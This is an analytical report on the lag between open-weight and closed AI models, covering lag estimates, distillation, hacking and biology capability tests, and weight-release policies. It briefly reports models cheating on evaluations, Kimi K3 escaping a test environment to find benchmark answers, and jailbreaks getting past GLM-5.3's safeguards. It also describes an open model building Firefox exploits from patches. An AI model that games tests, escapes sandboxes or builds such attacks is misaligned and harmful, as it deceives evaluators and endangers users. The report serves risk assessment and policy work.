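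The figure for the reasoning era also depends on the benchmarks. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's first R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, or 4.3 months. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the first R1 fell short, and an updated version caught up four months later.

yaroslavvb found an even larger fall, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. But the first of these figures is doubtful. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 was about three and a half months behind. yaroslavvb used an index built from today's hard benchmarks, on which old models score so low that their order is unreliable.

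AISI found a lag in hacking of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and of four to seven months in mid-2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the gap in general ability was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The evidence for a shrinking gap is therefore fairly good in hacking and mixed elsewhere.

Cloutier and colleagues suggest a cycle that could reconcile some of these results. A leading company makes a breakthrough and moves ahead, then competitors work out how it did so and close the gap until the next breakthrough. The gap would then seem to grow or shrink depending on which part of the cycle the data cover.

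### Gaps that have not closed yet

All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. Someone preparing defences usually wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that in advance, and it may be quite different from the past lag.

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend lines of Chinese and American models to forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The central forecast was March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is at least twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index. Forecasts based on Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends gave lags of under nine months.

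The forecast may have predicted too slow a catch-up in general ability. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 is several points above Mythos Preview on the ECI. However, Kimi K3 had already ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI.

In October, more than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had matched its score of 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, although Uren had argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap in hacking. GLM-5.3 scored five points lower. An average of only the gaps that have already closed leaves out such cases, so it tends to be too low just after a large jump.

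### Models held back from the public

Published lags use closed models' public release dates, but their developers had the models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and scaling01 estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 105 days later, on June 9.

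When Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on December 1, it was 175 days behind the public frontier. Counted from February 24, it was 280 days behind, or about nine months. The 280-day figure is rough because the version of Mythos Preview that employees used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested. Amazon also presumably finished Ergo before publishing it, and a fair comparison of private models would subtract that delay.

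Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models do poorly on private benchmarks, and companies withhold some of their models. The private lead may have become more important in 2026. In November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

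A lower loss usually goes with a more capable model, but the relationship is loose, so this doesn't mean capability is growing seven times faster. The record also covers only one company, and followers may be improving in the same way. But if leaders are speeding up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is about five points. If the leaders doubled their pace, the same lag would be more than nine points.

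### Distillation

Followers can save time by distillation, which lets them benefit from the leader's research without repeating it. A follower sends many questions to the leader's closed model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's answers.

Sources disagree about how much of the catch-up distillation explains. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. The official works for a government that was trying to stop the practice.

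scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the benchmark scores and found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, even though American companies had more chips and data. This fits large-scale distillation, but also several other explanations. It is easier to follow a path that someone else has found, Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index, and scaling01 looked mainly at the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest. scaling01 doesn't consider the method a good one and concludes only that distillation accounts for some part of the gains.

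Ordinary imitation probably matters too. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, competitors learned that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered, and they could then work towards that result knowing it was possible. A ban on distillation would not stop this kind of imitation.

### Access to chips

A follower may need much less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-5 in August 2025 at about 6.6 × 10^25 operations and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, less than six months later, at 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing power but scored 148.2 on the ECI, less than two points below GPT-5. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but error alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

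Better algorithms alone would hardly explain it. At the rate of progress that Pilz and colleagues found in image recognition, they would reduce the computation needed by only about a third over this period. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and faster algorithmic progress in language models could each explain some of the rest.

Chips still limit how often a follower can train a new model. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The November 2026 US rule on overseas data centres could restrict that access. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the effect of chip controls.

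If Moonshot were the only follower, and its models were always two months behind at release, a release every six months would give an average lag of five months. A release every twelve months would raise the average to eight months, with a peak of fourteen just before each new model. The lag at release would probably grow as well, since Moonshot would have less computing power for experiments. But other companies also publish open-weight models, and any of them could release one during the longer gaps between Moonshot's releases.

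### The falling cost of a given score

Even if nobody copied the leaders, running a model of a given quality would become cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, which means it halves a little more than every three months.

Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A steady 13-fold yearly decline would have cut the cost only about 47-fold.

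AISI found similar differences between open and closed models in its hacking tests. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. List prices include the seller's profit, so they somewhat overstate the difference in computing cost.

This decline affects who can use a capability more than who first develops it. An attacker who can afford only a tenth of a task's current price could afford the task in less than a year, if it resembles Epoch AI's benchmarks. Attackers may have to wait longer to run the model on their own hardware. Epoch AI's estimated lag of a year or less for models that run on consumer graphics cards is longer than most of its estimates for the best open-weight models, which often need a rack of expensive chips. A rule meant to keep a capability from large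 organisations therefore has to assume a shorter lag than one meant to keep it from individuals.

### How the leaders' releases change the lag

The measured lag depends partly on when leading companies choose to release their models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in September. If the company released its model immediately, the lag between releases is eight months. If it spent five months on safety tests and released the model in June, the lag is three months. A rule that requires a lag of at least six months would permit the open-weight model in the first case and forbid it in the second, although the model could do the same harm in both.

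The shorter figure is useful to a regulator because hospitals and software companies without early access had only three months with the closed model before the open-weight one came out. But it is a poor measure of how far ahead the leading company is.

The company's delay can also slow the followers. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and they learn less about what is possible if its developer keeps quiet. In the example, the open-weight model might then appear in November instead of September. The lag would be five months from the public release of the company's model and ten months from its completion.

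A lag measured in generations depends even more on the leaders' decisions. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that leading companies released a new model every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the current one. If each release counts as a generation, being "two generations behind" has shrunk from a lag of 14 months to a little over three.

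Past averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models has sometimes closed completely. In July 2024 it rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. A government that had planned its defences around an average lag of three months would have had no time to prepare.

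Something similar could happen if leading companies stop releasing their best models. If Anthropic's pause on new advanced models lasts and others join it, the public frontier will rise more slowly and open-weight models will come closer to it in points, even while private models move further ahead. A rule that requires a ten-point gap to the best public model would then become stricter without anyone changing it. Once the companies released their private models, the gap would suddenly widen, and the rule would permit open-weight models it had previously forbidden.

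## Tests of whether models behind the frontier can cause serious harm

Researchers have to test whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a virus, because a regulator can't infer this from the fact that the model is six months behind the frontier. They have found that open-weight models some months behind the frontier can attack widely used software. In biology, the largest public trial found that the leading models of mid-2025 gave little help, but much stronger models have since fallen behind the frontier.

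### Attacks on Firefox

Mozilla publishes fixes to the code of its Firefox web browser before it ships the update to users. Anyone who recognizes that a fix is for a security flaw can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Mozilla makes security fixes harder to spot by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026).

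Using a software fix to work out an attack used to be slow work for experts. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether an open-weight model could now do this alone. They used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. For each version of Firefox, the model got the browser, simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

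GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A criminal could use a web page containing such an attack to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. Firefox has about 200 million users.

The price of $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success, and much less for later ones.

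The six successes are also not independent evidence, because the attacks on the latest versions all needed the same unpublished second flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27 after Ament and colleagues reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. But an attacker can run the model again on each new set of fixes. Firefox now ships updates every week, so if a fix waits the full seven days to ship and an attack takes two days to build, the attacker has five days to use it.

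Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on those as well. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such models, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Whether a model met an absolute threshold worded as "can compromise a leading web browser" would have depended on which browser the testers chose.

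The severity of the harm is also debatable. Stolen passwords can cost people a lot of money, but this is far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### A capable model six months behind

In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. A rule requiring a six-month lag would have delayed its August release by only a month or two. A twelve-month rule would have delayed it until spring 2027, which might have given Mozilla time to find the second flaw and shorten the patch gap.

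A frontier model had reached this level earlier. Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it was better, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and required the attack to run code of the attacker's choosing, while GLM-5.3 could pick whichever fix looked most useful and only had to steal a file.

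Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. The models differed more in who could use them for harm than in this ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models tested.

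Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. However, Ament and colleagues also encountered no refusals from Z.ai or any other company whose servers they used.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 ranked it differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. A rule based on rank in hacking would have treated GLM-5.3 as a frontier model if it used CyberGym and as a follower if it used ExploitBench.

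The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Counting a single success is a suitable standard for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the threat if one failed attempt alerts the victim.

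A model that is clearly behind the frontier in hacking may still be dangerous. In July 2026 the American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, tested an earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack against the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work.

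The institutes nevertheless judged that Kimi K3 could, on its own, attack a small company's systems if they were poorly defended and had exploitable flaws. The main qualification is that somebody has to direct the model and give it initial access to the network. An eleven-step gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models might reassure a large bank, but it would do little to protect a small clinic with old software.

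### Novices in a biology laboratory

A chatbot that answers hard questions about viruses may be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025.

The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

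The five tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a harmless laboratory virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Nine successes are too few to rule out a useful effect from AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because success was much rarer, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

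The finer measurements suggest a modest benefit:

- In growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

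The researchers pooled the results after seeing the low completion rates, so the pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still makes a very large effect on this kind of work unlikely. If 100 in 1,000 novices could do a typical task without AI help, the central estimate implies that about 140 could do it with AI, and the top of the interval implies about 260.

The effect was probably small partly because the work was manual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't recognize, especially when choosing DNA fragments. Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although models can often give more useful answers from a photograph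 of a failed experiment than from a beginner's description.

### What the trial implies for newer models

The trial tested a fixed level of capability. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. The result is moderately reassuring about publishing a model that is no better than these at biology. It also suggests that the stronger safeguards Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 as a precaution may not have been necessary for this danger, though the trial was too small to be conclusive.

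A rank-based rule soon permits models that the trial didn't cover. In August 2026, a rule allowing the release of anything twelve months behind would have permitted models about as capable as the best ones in the trial. By December 2026, the same rule would permit models as capable as those from December 2025, which came out after the trial had ended. Open-weight models trailed by less than twelve months. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, already scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on general ability.

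The trial also doesn't show that these later models are dangerous. Improved written answers might do little for someone whose cells keep dying because of poor technique. But Hong and colleagues mention newer tools built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks where the 2025 models gave users poor help. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

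The trial may also overstate what a novice could do in practice. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The trial doesn't show what a group with money and some training could do, because people who can spot a wrong answer get more out of a model that is sometimes right.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. Under a twelve-month rule, a developer could publish the weights of an equally capable model in September 2027. Anyone who wants to rely on that rule needs evidence about models as capable as Opus 5.5, which a trial of Claude Opus 4 can't provide.

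### OpenAI's worst-case test

The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider how other people may modify it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further, as an attacker could after release.

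OpenAI made two versions of gpt-oss, one for biology and one for hacking. It trained the first on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web search. It trained the second on hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept both versions private and used them to answer two questions set out in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

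The first question was whether an attacker could bring the model to the High level of OpenAI's safety framework, which is an absolute threshold. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High. OpenAI used a ranking to decide whether a model had reached a fixed level, which is reasonable as long as its judgement about o3 was right.

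The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities that were freely available.

Asking both questions is safer than asking either alone. If OpenAI had asked only whether its model reached High, it could have published one just below that level that was still far better than anything attackers could download. If it had asked only whether the model was more dangerous than those already public, a dangerous model could have passed because an equally dangerous one was already available.

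Since then, other open-weight models have overtaken gpt-oss in some respects. CAISI tested several models on two hacking benchmarks while evaluating Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out later in 2025. CVE-Bench uses flaws from real software, and Cybench uses exercises from hacking competitions. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Model | Released | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
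| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |

Three months after its release, gpt-oss was behind Kimi K2 Thinking on one benchmark and still ahead on the other. It scored higher than DeepSeek's May model on both, by 14 points on Cybench. The model card compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only on biology, and these scores suggest that a comparison on hacking might have been less reassuring. But the table leaves out other open-weight models of the time, so it doesn't show how far gpt-oss was ahead of the best of them.

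CAISI also found that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking less than 5 percent as often in its first month as they had downloaded gpt-oss in its first month. Most of these people were surely not attackers, but the difference shows that a stronger free model can exist without many people using it. This weakens the argument that a release adds no risk once something better is available.

By the autumn of 2026, GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than gpt-oss. The additional risk from gpt-oss is therefore probably smaller now than when OpenAI published it. If OpenAI repeated its comparison today, it could publish a much more capable model and still report that it hardly advanced what was freely available. Only the question of whether a model reaches the High level would have the same answer for the same model, provided that the tests and training methods stayed the same.

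### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some developers have tried to make a model less dangerous without making it generally weaker. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed this material from both the training text and the simulated training environments, and kept the model's general programming skills.

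Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts to measure their effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the model was still more than twice as good at hacking as Kimi K3. A likely reason is that finding flaws in software depends heavily on understanding software, an ability that Moonshot wanted to keep.

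K3.1 Pro stayed close to the best closed models in programming. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin doesn't give a score for the version without the removal, so it is hard to tell how much the removal reduced ordinary skill. But a developer can evidently lower a dangerous capability by some amount and still have a model that ranks near the top. A rule based on general rank would give the developer no credit for this, because it would treat both versions as nearly the same model.

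Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is rank-based, despite the word "absolute". DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so the removal put K3.1 Pro just below a model that was already publicly available. The unmodified version would have scored above it. The standard does not determine whether a score of 81 percent is safe.

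Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check the scores when Moonshot announced them, because it had not yet published the weights. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The more important test now is whether somebody can restore the missing skill by training the model on material about cyberattacks, much of which is public. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss offers a method for testing this. If the skill is easy to restore, removing it mainly protects against people who use the model without further training.

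### Old weights, new training

The test of gpt-oss covered the training methods of August 2025, but people can keep improving published weights for years. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest how large those improvements may be. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models share a base model and that every gain in GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the later stages in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attacks was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

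GLM-5.2 came out in June, and GLM-5.3, built on the same base, followed in August. Even a careful test of GLM-5.2 in June would have underestimated what skilled people could make from that base within two months. Maier explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro also shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training. The hacking score rose from 33 to 81 percent in about three months.

Few attackers have the staff and computing power of Z.ai or Moonshot, so a criminal group probably couldn't have repeated this work, though a hostile state might be able to. Attackers with fewer resources can still benefit from better tools built around a model, or wait for someone else to publish an improved version. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore needs a margin below the danger level, and the size of that margin depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. A rank-based rule has the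 same problem, because how far the original model lagged the frontier doesn't limit what people later build from it.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 cheated to get some of its correct answers in another part of Irregular's evaluation. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 had earlier escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Such cheating inflates a model's problem-solving score, although the ability to break out of a closed test environment is itself worrying.

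The Firefox study largely avoids this difficulty because it was easy to check whether the web page had stolen the file. Biology has no equally easy check. The trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, and the paper appeared almost eight months later. If a developer started such a trial on the day a closed model came out, an open-weight model four months behind would be available well before the results. With a lag of twelve months, the results would arrive about four months before the open-weight release, early enough to stop it.

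## Decisions about publishing weights and staging access

A biology trial with human participants takes months, while leading AI companies release new models every few weeks, so developers have to base their decisions on weaker evidence that they can gather faster. Some publish the weights of an older model once a newer one is out. Others publish their best model, a separate smaller one, or nothing. For closed models, developers and the US government largely improvised a system of staged access during 2026.

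### What developers publish

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to a rank-based rule. When it released Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that xAI would publish the weights of the previous model, Grok 2, once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published them that August, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4, so Grok 2 was by then two generations old instead of the one Musk had promised. He could take this long because he alone decided when Grok 3 was stable. The promise also didn't depend on what Grok 2 could do.

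Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing it. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. These models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones, but only because their developers haven't caught up. If Moonshot took the lead and kept publishing everything, the weights of the most capable model would be public.

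Alibaba publishes the weights of some models but not others. Hedlin counts its Qwen3.8 among the leading open-weight models, but in November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This was probably more a commercial decision than a new safety policy, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

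OpenAI published a separate, weaker model, gpt-oss, after comparing it with models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such comparisons are "based on a moving target" and that this one had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

The American company Thinking Machines used a stricter version of the same comparison for its model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company asked whether publication would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company did not think it enough for Inkling to be no better than those models at dangerous tasks, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, could make an existing danger easier to exploit. Four outside organisations tested the model,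 and the company fine-tuned it to find its worst-case capabilities. This is a good way to run a marginal-risk test, but it still takes the risk of existing models as given.

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Meta once published its best models, then offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through its own service, and has since announced that it will publish the weights of version 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press.

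### Proposals for scheduled and tiered release

The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them. It also notes that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation.

Its proposal would give laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law in exchange for scheduled releases that first pass an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories are asking Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models.

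The schedule would work like a rank-based threshold, since it determines how old a model is when the public gets it. The evaluation could work like an absolute threshold, depending on the standard the evaluators apply. If they asked only whether a model was more dangerous than what people could already download, both parts of the rule would move with the frontier, and neither would stop a slow rise in risk. Because publication follows the evaluation, a dangerous model should miss its publication date, but a laboratory that had missed several dates would press for an easier test. A laboratory could also decline the antitrust protection and publish nothing.

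*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness that depend more on demonstrated safety than on timing. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download its weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding its weights. Some future models might not fit any safe tier.

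They leave the actual thresholds to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology. They worry about the current lack of common standards. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in 2025 and added safeguards, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. A higher general score doesn't show that R1 was as useful for making a weapon, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.

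The tier for verified downloads is vulnerable to leaks. If 500 researchers hold copies and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. Meta tried a similar arrangement with its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem but gives researchers less freedom to modify the model.

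*Position* (2025) suggests, as another compromise, requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models that researchers could study while the large models stayed closed. Their usefulness would depend on whether they share the large models' faults, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the large models.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open weights

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation.

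Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt's example of a lethal pandemic is Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million), and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. The rest of his figure may come from pandemics worse than Covid-19, or from one attack inspiring others, as mass shootings do. He stresses both possibilities but doesn't give a separate number for either.

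The estimate is an average over many possible years. In most of them nobody would die, and in a few of them millions would. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The model really does give amateurs significant help. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3 could already do this if someone got the best out of it. The later laboratory trial, in which novices used o3 among other models, suggests that the chance was lower.
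- Without the release, no equally capable open-weight model exists, and closed models have good safeguards. Once one such model is public, publishing a second adds far fewer deaths.
- Enough people with at least slight competence want to carry out a biological attack. Greenblatt considers this the main uncertainty.
- Society has not yet adopted much better defences, such as strict screening of DNA orders.

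A reader of the essay compared Greenblatt's estimate with the historical death toll from epidemics. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. The deaths Greenblatt estimates would raise this toll by about 4 percent.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the expected cost of open weights at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that cost on economic grounds alone, open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than the same models would if offered only through a developer's service. He doubts they would. Özcan and colleagues cite a study that expects open-source software to add about 2.2 percent to national output in the long run, but that figure covers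 all open-source software, and most users would get much of the benefit of an AI model from a closed version.

### The benefits he sets against the deaths

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks such releases are probably good on balance, because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of all people, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both the research and the public awareness could reduce the chance of a takeover.

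On his figures, the reduction could be small. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open weights caused 100,000 deaths, it would prevent as many as it caused by reducing that total by about 0.006 percent, or one part in 16,000. Someone who expected AI to kill 1 percent of people would need a reduction of about 0.12 percent.

The small break-even figure can also support the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt accepts that open weights might help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If this raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000 more than the safety research lowered it, the release would do twice the harm. Nobody has measured either effect, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about which small effect is larger. Greenblatt doesn't try to justify his judgement fully, and he adds that the benefits would shrink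 if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

He calls such a release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and would regard it as an aggressive act if a company decided on it alone. He wouldn't campaign for it, but he advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it.

Even Greenblatt favours an absolute limit, though a higher one than most safety frameworks set. He thinks open weights will probably be bad once models can make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects the biological risk to be much higher once models can speed up research on new weapons. Below that level, he wants developers to remove virology from the training data, which he guesses would cut the risk by half or two thirds, leaving about 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths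 a year. Better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this stage.

### The case for openness

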